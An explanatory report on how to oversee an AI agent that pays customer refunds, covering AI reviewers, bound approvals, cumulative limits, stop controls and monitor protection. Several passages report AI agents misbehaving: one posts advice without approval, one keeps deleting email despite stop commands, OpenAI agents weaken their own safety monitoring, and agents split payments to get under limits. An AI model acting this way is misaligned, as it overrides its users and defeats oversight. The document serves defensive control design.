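Anthropic and Amazon disagree about how much an AI reviewer should see from the agent it reviews. In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and withholds the file and web page contents because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on real mistakes.

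In the Amazon system, the reviewer reads the agent's reason for an action, calls the action safe or risky, and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. The agent then keeps, changes or withdraws the action. If they still disagree after another round of discussion, a person decides. In tests on 37 computing tasks, only 2.4% of the reviewed actions went to a person, and about 6% ended with the agent taking a safer route.

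Review added a median of 8.6 seconds per action and about 50% more text for the models to process, but did not significantly affect how many tasks the agent completed. The tests did not measure how much harm review prevents. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can omit something important from its stated reason, such as where a value came from.

Anthropic's approach looks safer for refunds. The reviewer can check the order, the warehouse log and the proposed payment without reading the agent's argument for paying. If the reviewer blocks a refund, it can still tell the agent what is missing.

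### Approving plans or steps

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the whole job, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. It also arrives once, before any work has started, when changes are easy to make. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because many of the rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach.

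According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents work from start to finish without asking for approval and show the user only the result. That may be fine for a draft report, but a user would see a refund only after the money had gone.

For the recalled kettle, the agent could ask a clerk to approve 600 refunds of $45 one at a time, which would take 30 hours at three minutes each. Or it could present a single plan with the list of buyers, the amount for each, the $27,000 total and the recall notice. The clerk would probably catch more errors in an hour reviewing that plan than in 30 hours of separate approvals, because a duplicate customer or a wrong model number is easier to see in a list.

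Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, so a fixed rule should compare each payment with the approved list and refuse any that differs. If the agent finds 40 more buyers the next day, paying them requires a new approval.

### Rules that hand the decision back

Writing rules in advance should spare people from deciding every case, but only if the rules determine what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

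One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest. The third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who or what decided | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when a prompt appeared |
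|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| An AI reviewer, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People with standing rules blocked the fewest excess actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some people may also have wanted what they approved, as a traveller might welcome an unrequested offer of $12 insurance.

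The AI reviewer in this study referred all seven excess actions to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. Claude Code's reviewer blocks a dangerous action and lets the agent try another approach, turning to the user only if the agent makes no progress. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. The retailer should also use "ask" sparingly. If a refund to a new bank account is never acceptable, the rule should block it, because a clerk who sees the request 30 times a day will eventually approve one.

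### The staffing

Suppose that rules and the AI reviewer settle 90% of the refunds, and clerks decide the other 10%, or 400 cases a day. At three minutes each, these cases take 20 hours. The retailer would need three clerks on duty each day, and about five on the payroll to cover a seven-day week.

| Share of refunds that need a person | Cases a day | Hours at one minute each | Hours at three minutes each |
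|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 5% | 200 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10% | 400 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 66.7 | 200 |

Each of the three clerks would decide about 133 cases a day, far more than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in 20. Refund clerks may do better because they have three minutes per case and reviewing cases is their job, but the retailer should still break up their day with other work.

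Which 400 cases the clerks review matters as much as how many they review. If 80 of the day's 4,000 proposed refunds are bad, a random sample of 400 would contain about eight of them. If the rules and the AI reviewer instead select 400 suspicious cases that include 60 of the bad refunds, about one in seven cases the clerks review will be bad. The clerks can then stop many more bad refunds, and finding them more often gives the clerks a reason to stay alert.

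The retailer also has to plan for busy weeks. If requests double in January, the clerks will need 40 hours a day between them. Three clerks working eight hours each would have less than two minutes per case, which would weaken the check without anyone having decided to weaken it. The retailer should decide before January whether to hire temporary reviewers or let customers wait longer.

### When the law requires two people

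The EU's AI Act requires a second person's check when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric features, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as when a person unlocks a phone.

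The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the check for some of the people who most need it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* explains the exception only by referring to the "specificities" of these areas.

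The recital also allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Automatic logs of their separate verifications can be enough to show compliance. The law therefore requires two decisions but allows both to rest on the same evidence. If both people compare the same blurred photograph with the same database picture, they may both mistake a close resemblance for a match.

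This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The rule doesn't cover refunds, and having a second clerk check all 400 cases would double the work to 40 hours a day. The retailer could require two approvals only for actions like the $27,000 kettle plan.

### What the reviewer has to see

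Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it. Their ability to do this depends largely on what the screen shows them. A prompt that reads "Refund $180 to customer? Approve / Reject" gives a clerk almost no information for judging the refund.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four displays on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent built the file from the full invoice records.

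| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

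Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence saved time and seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but with 20 people per display, that further reduction could be due to chance. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

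Fuller information also made people refuse more legitimate requests. If the same rates applied to the retailer's 400 cases, 60 of them bad, people shown the fullest display instead of the barest would stop about 18 more bad refunds a day and refuse about 20 more good ones. That is probably worth it if refused customers can easily appeal, and doubtful otherwise.

For the $180 refund, a useful screen might look like this:

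| The clerk's question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | The relevant clause, word for word |
| What exactly will happen? | $180 to the card that paid for the order, taken from the payment request itself |
| What would the combined effect be? | The agent has already refunded $95 on this order, so the customer would get back $275 on a purchase of $240 |
| What is the evidence? | The warehouse scanned one of two items, and the courier's system did not respond |
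| Can anyone undo it? | Only if the customer returns the money |

Both refunds are under the $200 limit, and a clerk who saw only the second might well approve it. The statement of the combined effect makes the problem obvious. It should come from the order and payment records, with links to them, because the agent's own summary would repeat any mistake the agent had made. The statement can still be wrong, and a confident error could mislead the clerk more than a plain log would. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when the statement is false.

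The clerk also needs to know why the courier's answer is missing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) distinguishes a lookup that found nothing from one that failed or returned outdated information. If the screen shows "no delivery recorded" in all of these cases, the clerk may refuse an honest customer because a server was down. A third button, "ask for more evidence", would give the clerk an alternative to guessing.

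### Bound approvals

A clerk's careful decision is worth little if the agent can change the payment afterwards. A bound approval is valid once, for one exactly specified action. It works in five steps:

1. **Specify the action.** The agent writes the refund in a fixed format, with the order number, amount, currency, destination card and an expiry time. "Refund the customer as discussed" is too vague to approve.
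2. **Record its fingerprint.** Software outside the agent's control runs the specification through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing $45 to $145 produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one.
3. **Approve that fingerprint.** The clerk sees a screen generated from the same specification. The approval records the fingerprint, the clerk's identity and the time.
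4. **Recheck before execution.** The payment software calculates the fingerprint of the instruction it is about to carry out and compares it with the approved one. It also checks that the approval has not expired and that nobody has already refunded the order.
5. **Use it once.** The payment software marks the approval as spent, so the same approval cannot pay a second refund.

If the payment software crashes after sending the money but before recording it, the approval will still look unused. The software should therefore give any retry the same identifying number as the original payment, so that the payment provider can recognise the duplicate.

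The Amazon system does something similar with Makefiles, which are lists of commands for building software. An agent may edit one, but only a person can approve it for use. The approval is a fingerprint of the exact text the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

Jing built and tested a fuller version for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, and treats silence as refusal. A separate executor rechecks the approval and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the records. When a customer is waiting for a refund, silence should probably delay payment until someone decides, rather than reject the claim.

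The benchmark contained 313 cases. With no controls, 98.3% of the attacks that could run succeeded. The approval system reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where a program can write, reduced it to 7.7%. Rechecking the file's fingerprint just before execution did not change these rates, but the system then blocked 90.3% of attacks on the approval itself, up from 61.3%. A bound approval ensures that the action that runs is the one someone approved, but if the clerk approves a false claim, the retailer will still pay it.

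These results come from one researcher testing their own system on one computer. The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, the rate was 7.6%, but different attacks succeeded. Jing also found four faults in the software, all by running it rather than by reviewing the design.

The system refused six of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The policy gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it permitted writing in fewer places than the gate did. The retailer would have the same problem if its mandate allowed refunds of up to $200 but its payment provider capped them at $150. Refusing one legitimate refund in nine would give the clerks more than 400 cases a day on top of the 400 the retailer had planned for, roughly doubling their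 work.

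## Weighing the combined effect of many permitted actions

A clerk who approves one refund, however carefully, does not see the thousands of others the agent pays that day. The finance director, as consequence owner, has to notice when the refunds together harm the retailer or a whole group of customers, and stop the harm.

### How permitted actions add up to harm

The simplest way for permitted actions to combine into a breach is by adding up to more than an overall limit. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which five customer-service agents dealt with the same customer in turn. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter. The agents could look up earlier payments, but the total still exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and at least once with each of the ten AI models tested. Under stronger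 performance pressure, the agents paid more and checked the history less often. After AI tools diagnosed the problem and changed the workflow's controls, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, although these used only one model.

Some actions are harmful only in a particular order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. That email could leak the data, whereas an email sent before the agent read anything could not. At the retailer, a customer may cancel a return and get the parcel back. Cancelling is harmless before the refund, but a customer who cancels afterwards ends up with both the shoes and the money.

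Hand-offs cause problems when each system has only part of the case. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. In one run, a summary left out that qualification, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer described the discount as approved. The final email misstated the discount's status in 38 of 150 runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two related weaknesses of such systems: no single record contains all the information, and no agent compares the output with the overall task.

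An agent can get around a limit on individual actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If the payment software rejects a $600 refund for a television, the agent could send three payments of $200 instead. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because its task is to settle the claim and it treats the rejection as an obstacle.

Checks can also fail because each relies on another. *Agon* (2026) describes a research project in which AI agents had separate roles, such as scientist, auditor and writer. An error went through even though anyone could have found it by comparing the results files with the project's stated threshold. The scientist assumed the auditor had checked, and the writer relied on the scientist. At the retailer, the fraud team might stop screening cheap items and the warehouse might stop scanning them, each assuming the other still checks.

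The agent is unlikely to catch all this. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks in which they could recognize the harm only by combining facts from several screens. When the decisive page was on the agent's route, a DeepSeek model opened it in every run but still completed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents that had the information often failed to act on it, so the retailer needs something other than the agent to check the combined effect.

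### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The software did not use AI.

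To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new code for its router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

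In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades, or about 19,000 per order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

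Knight had several controls, but none of them could stop the router when the total grew too large. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, which no software enforced. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

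Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started running Power Peg too.

A second technician might well have found the missing code, as the SEC points out. But that review would have protected Knight only against this particular mistake, while an automatic limit on total exposure would have reduced the loss whatever the cause. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when another of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking more broadly whether the company could prevent erroneous orders.

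### A legal duty to check the total

The SEC had already required such a limit. Its Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. The *Code of Federal Regulations* (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate", both for each customer and for the broker itself. The broker must also reject individual orders of the wrong price or size. Guidance from SEC staff lists these requirements separately, so a broker cannot meet the aggregate requirement just by checking each order's price and size.

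The timing of the check matters too. Knight's monitoring screen showed positions after the trades, but the rule requires controls that stop the orders from going out. In what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, Knight paid $12 million to settle, less than 3% of the loss that the missing limit had contributed to.

A limit needs rules about who may change it. *FINRA's Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms that let staff adjust thresholds during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or that do not make sure temporary changes expire. It also finds that some firms still rely too heavily on separate controls without considering them together. At the retailer, raising the refund agent's daily cap for a sale should require two people, and the cap should return to its old value automatically when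 the sale ends.

### When the harm passes through a person

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta asked an AI agent only to analyse a question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to *The Information*'s "Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert", the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the agent's inaccurate advice and exposed sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

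Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it added that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the exposure. The employee changed the settings, but posting the answer was also an action, and it took away the engineer's chance to correct the advice before anyone relied on it. The agent was allowed to post and the employee was allowed to make changes that exposed the data. Together, these permissions led to a breach that would have been hard to foresee from either one alone.

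The retailer could have a similar problem if shop staff ask the refund agent how to interpret the returns policy. If the agent tells them that worn shoes qualify, staff will pay those refunds under their own logins, and the agent's daily total will look normal. The finance director therefore needs to see all refunds, whoever pays them. If staff also record when they relied on the agent's advice, the director can trace a sudden increase to its source.

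### The consequence owner

The head of customer service would be a poor choice of consequence owner, because halting refunds would bring complaints to their own department. The finance director bears more of the cost of overpaying. But the director may be too relaxed about wrongful refusals, which save money, so the role has to cover responsibility for harm to customers as well as losses to the retailer.

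An experiment with teams of AI agents supports giving one party responsibility for the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set targets for catching cases and for keeping costs down, and no program could meet both. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

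With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix it after discovering this. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference.

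Group chats, mutual reviews and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, worked better, and combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. The combination also helped most on a second task, recommending news articles, but it only partly closed the gap for one model. Shared responsibility explained less of the problem on that task.

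These were AI agents from one company, so the results may not carry over to a finance department. They still suggest giving the finance director a written definition of an unacceptable result, a current view of the total, and the power to halt payments without anyone else's agreement. The definition might include more than $10,000 a day in wrong refunds, or more than 20 customers a day wrongly refused.

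### Cumulative limits

A cumulative limit caps the total of many actions, in addition to the limit on each action. The retailer needs several cumulative limits because each measures a different kind of excess.

| What the limit counts | Example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $280,000 a day | A widespread error that raises payments |
| Number | 5,000 refunds a day | A fault that sends many tiny or duplicate payments |
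| Money per customer | $400 in 30 days, then a clerk decides | Split refunds and repeated false claims |
| Refusals per customer | Two in a row, then a clerk decides | A customer whose valid claims the agent keeps rejecting |

The software should check the limit before each payment. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which AI agents overspent, notes that checks made after an action let one excessive action through per session. One extra refund of $200 is trivial, but 50 copies of the agent could read the same remaining allowance at once and together overspend by almost $10,000. To prevent this, the software can reserve the money before each payment and release it if the payment fails.

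*Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, enforces a shared limit by deducting each helper's allowance from the parent agent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by delegating work. The developers fixed the fault in the next version.

### A misread refund policy

Suppose the retailer refunds delivery charges only when it was at fault, but the agent misreads the policy and refunds them to everyone. This adds an average of $20 to each request. Every refund is still below $200 and matches an amount the customer paid, so it passes the individual checks. At 4,000 requests a day, the agent overpays by $80,000 daily, raising the daily total from $240,000 to $320,000. If the finance department reconciles refunds monthly, it discovers the mistake after 30 days, when the overpayments total $2.4 million.

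With a daily cap of $280,000, payments stop after 3,500 requests at an average of $80. By then, the retailer has overpaid 3,500 × $20, or $70,000. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, payments stop at 9 p.m., and 500 customers have to wait.

The cap saves most of the money only if someone finds the cause. If the cap resets at midnight and the agent resumes, the retailer loses another $70,000 the next day. After 30 days it has lost $2.1 million, almost as much as with no cap. The agent should therefore stay paused until the finance director has an explanation, while clerks handle the most urgent refunds.

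A limit on the average refund would detect this error sooner. Suppose individual refunds typically differ from their average by about $50 (the standard deviation). The standard deviation for the average of 400 unrelated refunds is then $50 ÷ √400, or $2.50. An alarm at $70 would be four standard deviations above the normal $60, so chance alone would almost never set it off. The misreading would trigger it within about 400 requests, or two and a half hours, after about $8,000 in overpayments. A sale on expensive televisions could also raise the average, so this alarm should alert the finance director rather than stop every payment.

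The daily cap would miss several other errors:

| Error | What happens to the daily total | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaying by $30,000 a day | Rises to $270,000, still under the cap, and costs $900,000 in 30 days | A daily check on the average refund |
| The same $20 error on a quiet day with 3,000 requests | Reaches $240,000, the same as a normal day | A cap that adjusts to the number of requests |
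| Wrongly refusing valid claims | Falls | A minimum as well as a maximum, and a count of appeals |
| Wrong payments that wrong refusals cancel out | Stays the same | Careful review of a random sample |
| Paying the right amounts to the wrong customers | Stays the same | Matching each payment to its order |

A gradual increase can also stay under a cap that is based on recent spending. If the retailer resets the cap each month to a sixth above the previous month's average, refunds could grow by 10% a month without reaching the cap. After six months, the daily total would be about $425,000. Comparing the average refund with the same month a year earlier would reveal the increase.

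The cap can also halt legitimate refunds. If requests double in January, normal payments will reach the $280,000 cap by about 2 p.m. The retailer should raise the cap before then, for a fixed period, and base the increase on expected requests rather than on what the agent is paying.

### Rules that read the history of a case

Cumulative limits control totals, but they don't prevent a customer from cancelling a return after receiving the refund. For that, the software needs a rule that considers what has already happened in the case. Kaptein and colleagues describe such a rule as a function:

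**π(A, P, s, Σ) = the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule**

A is the agent, P is the list of steps it has taken on the task, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the agents have done. An ordinary access permission usually depends only on the agent and the type of action. A rule against cancelling a return after a refund also depends on P, and a daily spending cap depends on Σ.

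If several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine them into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

**v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)**

Ten rules that each give a 5% probability combine to give a probability of about 40%. This calculation treats the rules as independent, so it exaggerates the risk if all ten react to the same unusual address. Organisations are advised to run new rules without enforcing them at first, to see which legitimate actions they would block. For refunds, most of the useful rules can be simple yes-or-no checks: never refund more in total on an order than the customer paid, and never send back a parcel after refunding it. The first rule also stops an agent from splitting an excessive refund into small payments.

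The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes software from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein works. The software's shared record may lag when many agents act at once. A short delay may not matter for some rules, but a spending limit needs an up-to-date total. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their method catches incidental violations but cannot anticipate an agent that plans its steps to stay below every threshold.

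Google researchers tested rules of this kind in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Sapien requires the agent to read the transaction history first, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount in that history. A language model writes these rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content, so hostile text in an email cannot change them.

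The tests assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent, and measured how many attacks the rules would still prevent.

| Type of task | Attacks blocked by a list of permitted tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Long tasks, one model | 32% | 65% |

On the long tasks, the agent's success rate with Sapien stayed within four percentage points of its rate without rules. Most attacks that still succeeded depended on meaning, such as a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. Writing the rules took an average of 148 seconds on long tasks, which is too slow to repeat for every refund. The retailer could write one set in advance, because its refunds follow much the same steps.

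Each Sapien policy covers a single task, so it would not detect that 4,000 refunds, each consistent with its own history, had together exceeded the budget. The retailer needs both these policies and a control on the total amount refunded.

Similar rules can track information instead of money. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes labelling data on a four-level scale from public to restricted. A session takes on the highest level of any data the agent has read, and the software blocks later actions that would break the rules for that level. This would stop the database leak, but it could also block a harmless email because the agent had opened a restricted file an hour earlier. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) would also check the content of the proposed action and where its data came from, which could avoid some of these refusals.

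### A stop the agent cannot override

A stop command is unreliable if it only works when the agent obeys it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher who gave an agent access to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite several stop commands from her phone, so she had to end the program herself.

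At the retailer, the stop should therefore act on the payment software, which would reject every request from the refund agent and its helpers. The agent could keep reading orders and preparing recommendations, but it could not pay anyone or restore its own access. As with the permissions check, payments should stop if the software that checks the limits fails.

The retailer can avoid a delay like Knight's by deciding in advance that payments stop automatically at the cap, and that the finance director may stop them earlier on suspicion alone. In either case, the retailer can investigate after payments have stopped.

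### Looking for unsafe combinations

An organisation can search for these problems before an agent starts work. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in how the parts of a system control one another, including hazards that arise when every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that STPA suits AI embedded in larger systems and can reveal risky situations that are not obvious.

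The method has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The retailer might name large wrongful payments as a loss, and "the agent keeps paying while the total is abnormal" as a hazard that leads to it. Reversing the hazard gives a requirement, a technique that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also applies to advanced AI: the agent must not keep paying while the total is abnormal.
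2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what can control the agent, what commands they can give, and what information comes back to them.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask how giving it, or failing to give it, could cause the hazard.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why someone might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect.

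For the command "halt refund payments", the third step might produce this table:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The payment provider sends totals only once a day, so the finance director sees nothing unusual |
| Someone gives it at the wrong time | A product recall raises refunds for a good reason, and the halt leaves customers without their money |
| Someone gives it too late or in the wrong order | Clerks take over before they know which payments are still in progress, and pay some customers twice |
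| It ends too soon | The cap resets at midnight, before anyone has found the cause |

In the last example, the cap resets as its designer intended, and the agent resumes because it has a new allowance. A test of each part alone would find no fault.

Before the accident, Knight's staff reviewed its controls by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. STPA is meant to improve on this kind of review. It starts with the loss, so an analyst using it would have had to ask what could stop the router from trading too much.

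The method doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, and it can miss anything the diagram leaves out. If the retailer's diagram omits the shop staff who ask the agent for advice, the analysis will probably not predict an incident like Meta's. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with a small pilot, in which one or two people study one threat. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

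### The problem of many hands

An old objection to dividing duties is that when many people contribute to a result, nobody is responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. After a month of wrong refunds, the head of customer service could point to the validator's report, the validator to the requests they tested, and the permissions team to the mandate, and all of them might be telling the truth.

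*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how this can happen in software development. A human reviewer relies on automated tests, the tests rely on the agents' reports that they have finished, and the coordinating software checks only that every step is complete. Each part works as specified, but nobody has both the authority to approve the result and the capacity to verify it. Adding agents makes this worse because they produce decisions faster than people can check them.

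In human organisations, a chain of command normally limits the problem by settling who bears ultimate responsibility. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems lack this protection because the coordinating agent has nominal authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, and those agents act without knowing the wider context.

Giving every duty to one party would make it clear whom to blame, but that party could also make a mistake and conceal it. *Agon* considers merging its agents into one and concludes that this would close the gaps between roles but would lose the auditor's fresh look at the scientist's assumptions. In that project, a human scientist covered the gaps.

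It is better to divide the work but make one person responsible for the total. The validator is still responsible for the tests, and the permissions team for the agent's access. The finance director is responsible for what the payments add up to, even if each one was within its limit.

Knight also shows that naming a person is not enough. The Market Access Rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. In March 2012, five months before the accident, the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The chief executive did not notice this drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar error. All nine believed that Knight complied with the rule.

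A named owner can also become a scapegoat. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator's position when they are blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. A finance director who sees refund totals once a month and cannot halt payments is in that position. Australia's Cabinet was in a similar one when it approved Robodebt without seeing the main legal objection. Before the agent starts making payments, the retailer can test the arrangement by estimating how much money would be gone before the director could discover an error and stop it. In the delivery-charge example, with monthly reconciliation, that amount is $2.4 million.

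## Protecting the records and testing the controls

The finance director can halt refunds in time only if the figures on the screen are right. Those figures come from a log. A monitor raises an alarm when they look wrong, and tests show whether the alarm works. Anyone who can edit the log, the monitor or the tests can make a failing refund agent appear to be working properly.

### Keeping the monitor out of reach

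People can weaken a monitor without bad intentions. The refund team might raise the alarm threshold for the average refund from $70 to $80 because a television sale keeps setting it off, then forget to lower it. The misreading of the delivery charge policy, which raised the average to $80, might then go unnoticed for weeks.

*Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, the accounting firm BDO's advice to internal auditors, warns that the power to change approval paths, loosen tolerance settings or build and trigger bots can weaken control as much as a traditional access conflict. The retailer should therefore add the monitor's settings to its conflict matrix and deny access to those settings to the agent and everyone who develops or manages it.

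Tests need limits on who can read them as well as who can edit them. A developer who has seen the test cases can adjust an AI reviewer until it passes them, without making it any better at catching other errors.

Jing's system keeps the policy gate, its rules, the log and the auditor outside the area where the agent can write. Jing also sealed fingerprints of the gate's code and its 17 rules outside that area, so that any later change would show. The retailer's auditors could likewise keep a fingerprint of the approved monitor settings and compare it with the live settings every night.

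In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI then updated Auto-Review, the reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding tool Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that OpenAI already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, and has now given it specific instructions about monitoring.

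OpenAI also plans to make each type of workload have its own safety case for monitoring, and to have software shut down those that fail to comply. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research workload that uses agents had to have an approved safety case by November.

The safety-case rule is probably the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing each attempt. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for what the agents did, so a control that works whatever the cause is useful. But the rule separates duties only if someone outside the workload's team approves the safety case.

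### What a record has to hold

A good record lets an outsider reconstruct a refund without asking anyone who took part in it.

| The outsider's question | What the record holds | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | The agent's identity and version, its mandate, the order, the amount, the card and the evidence it read | The software that runs the agent |
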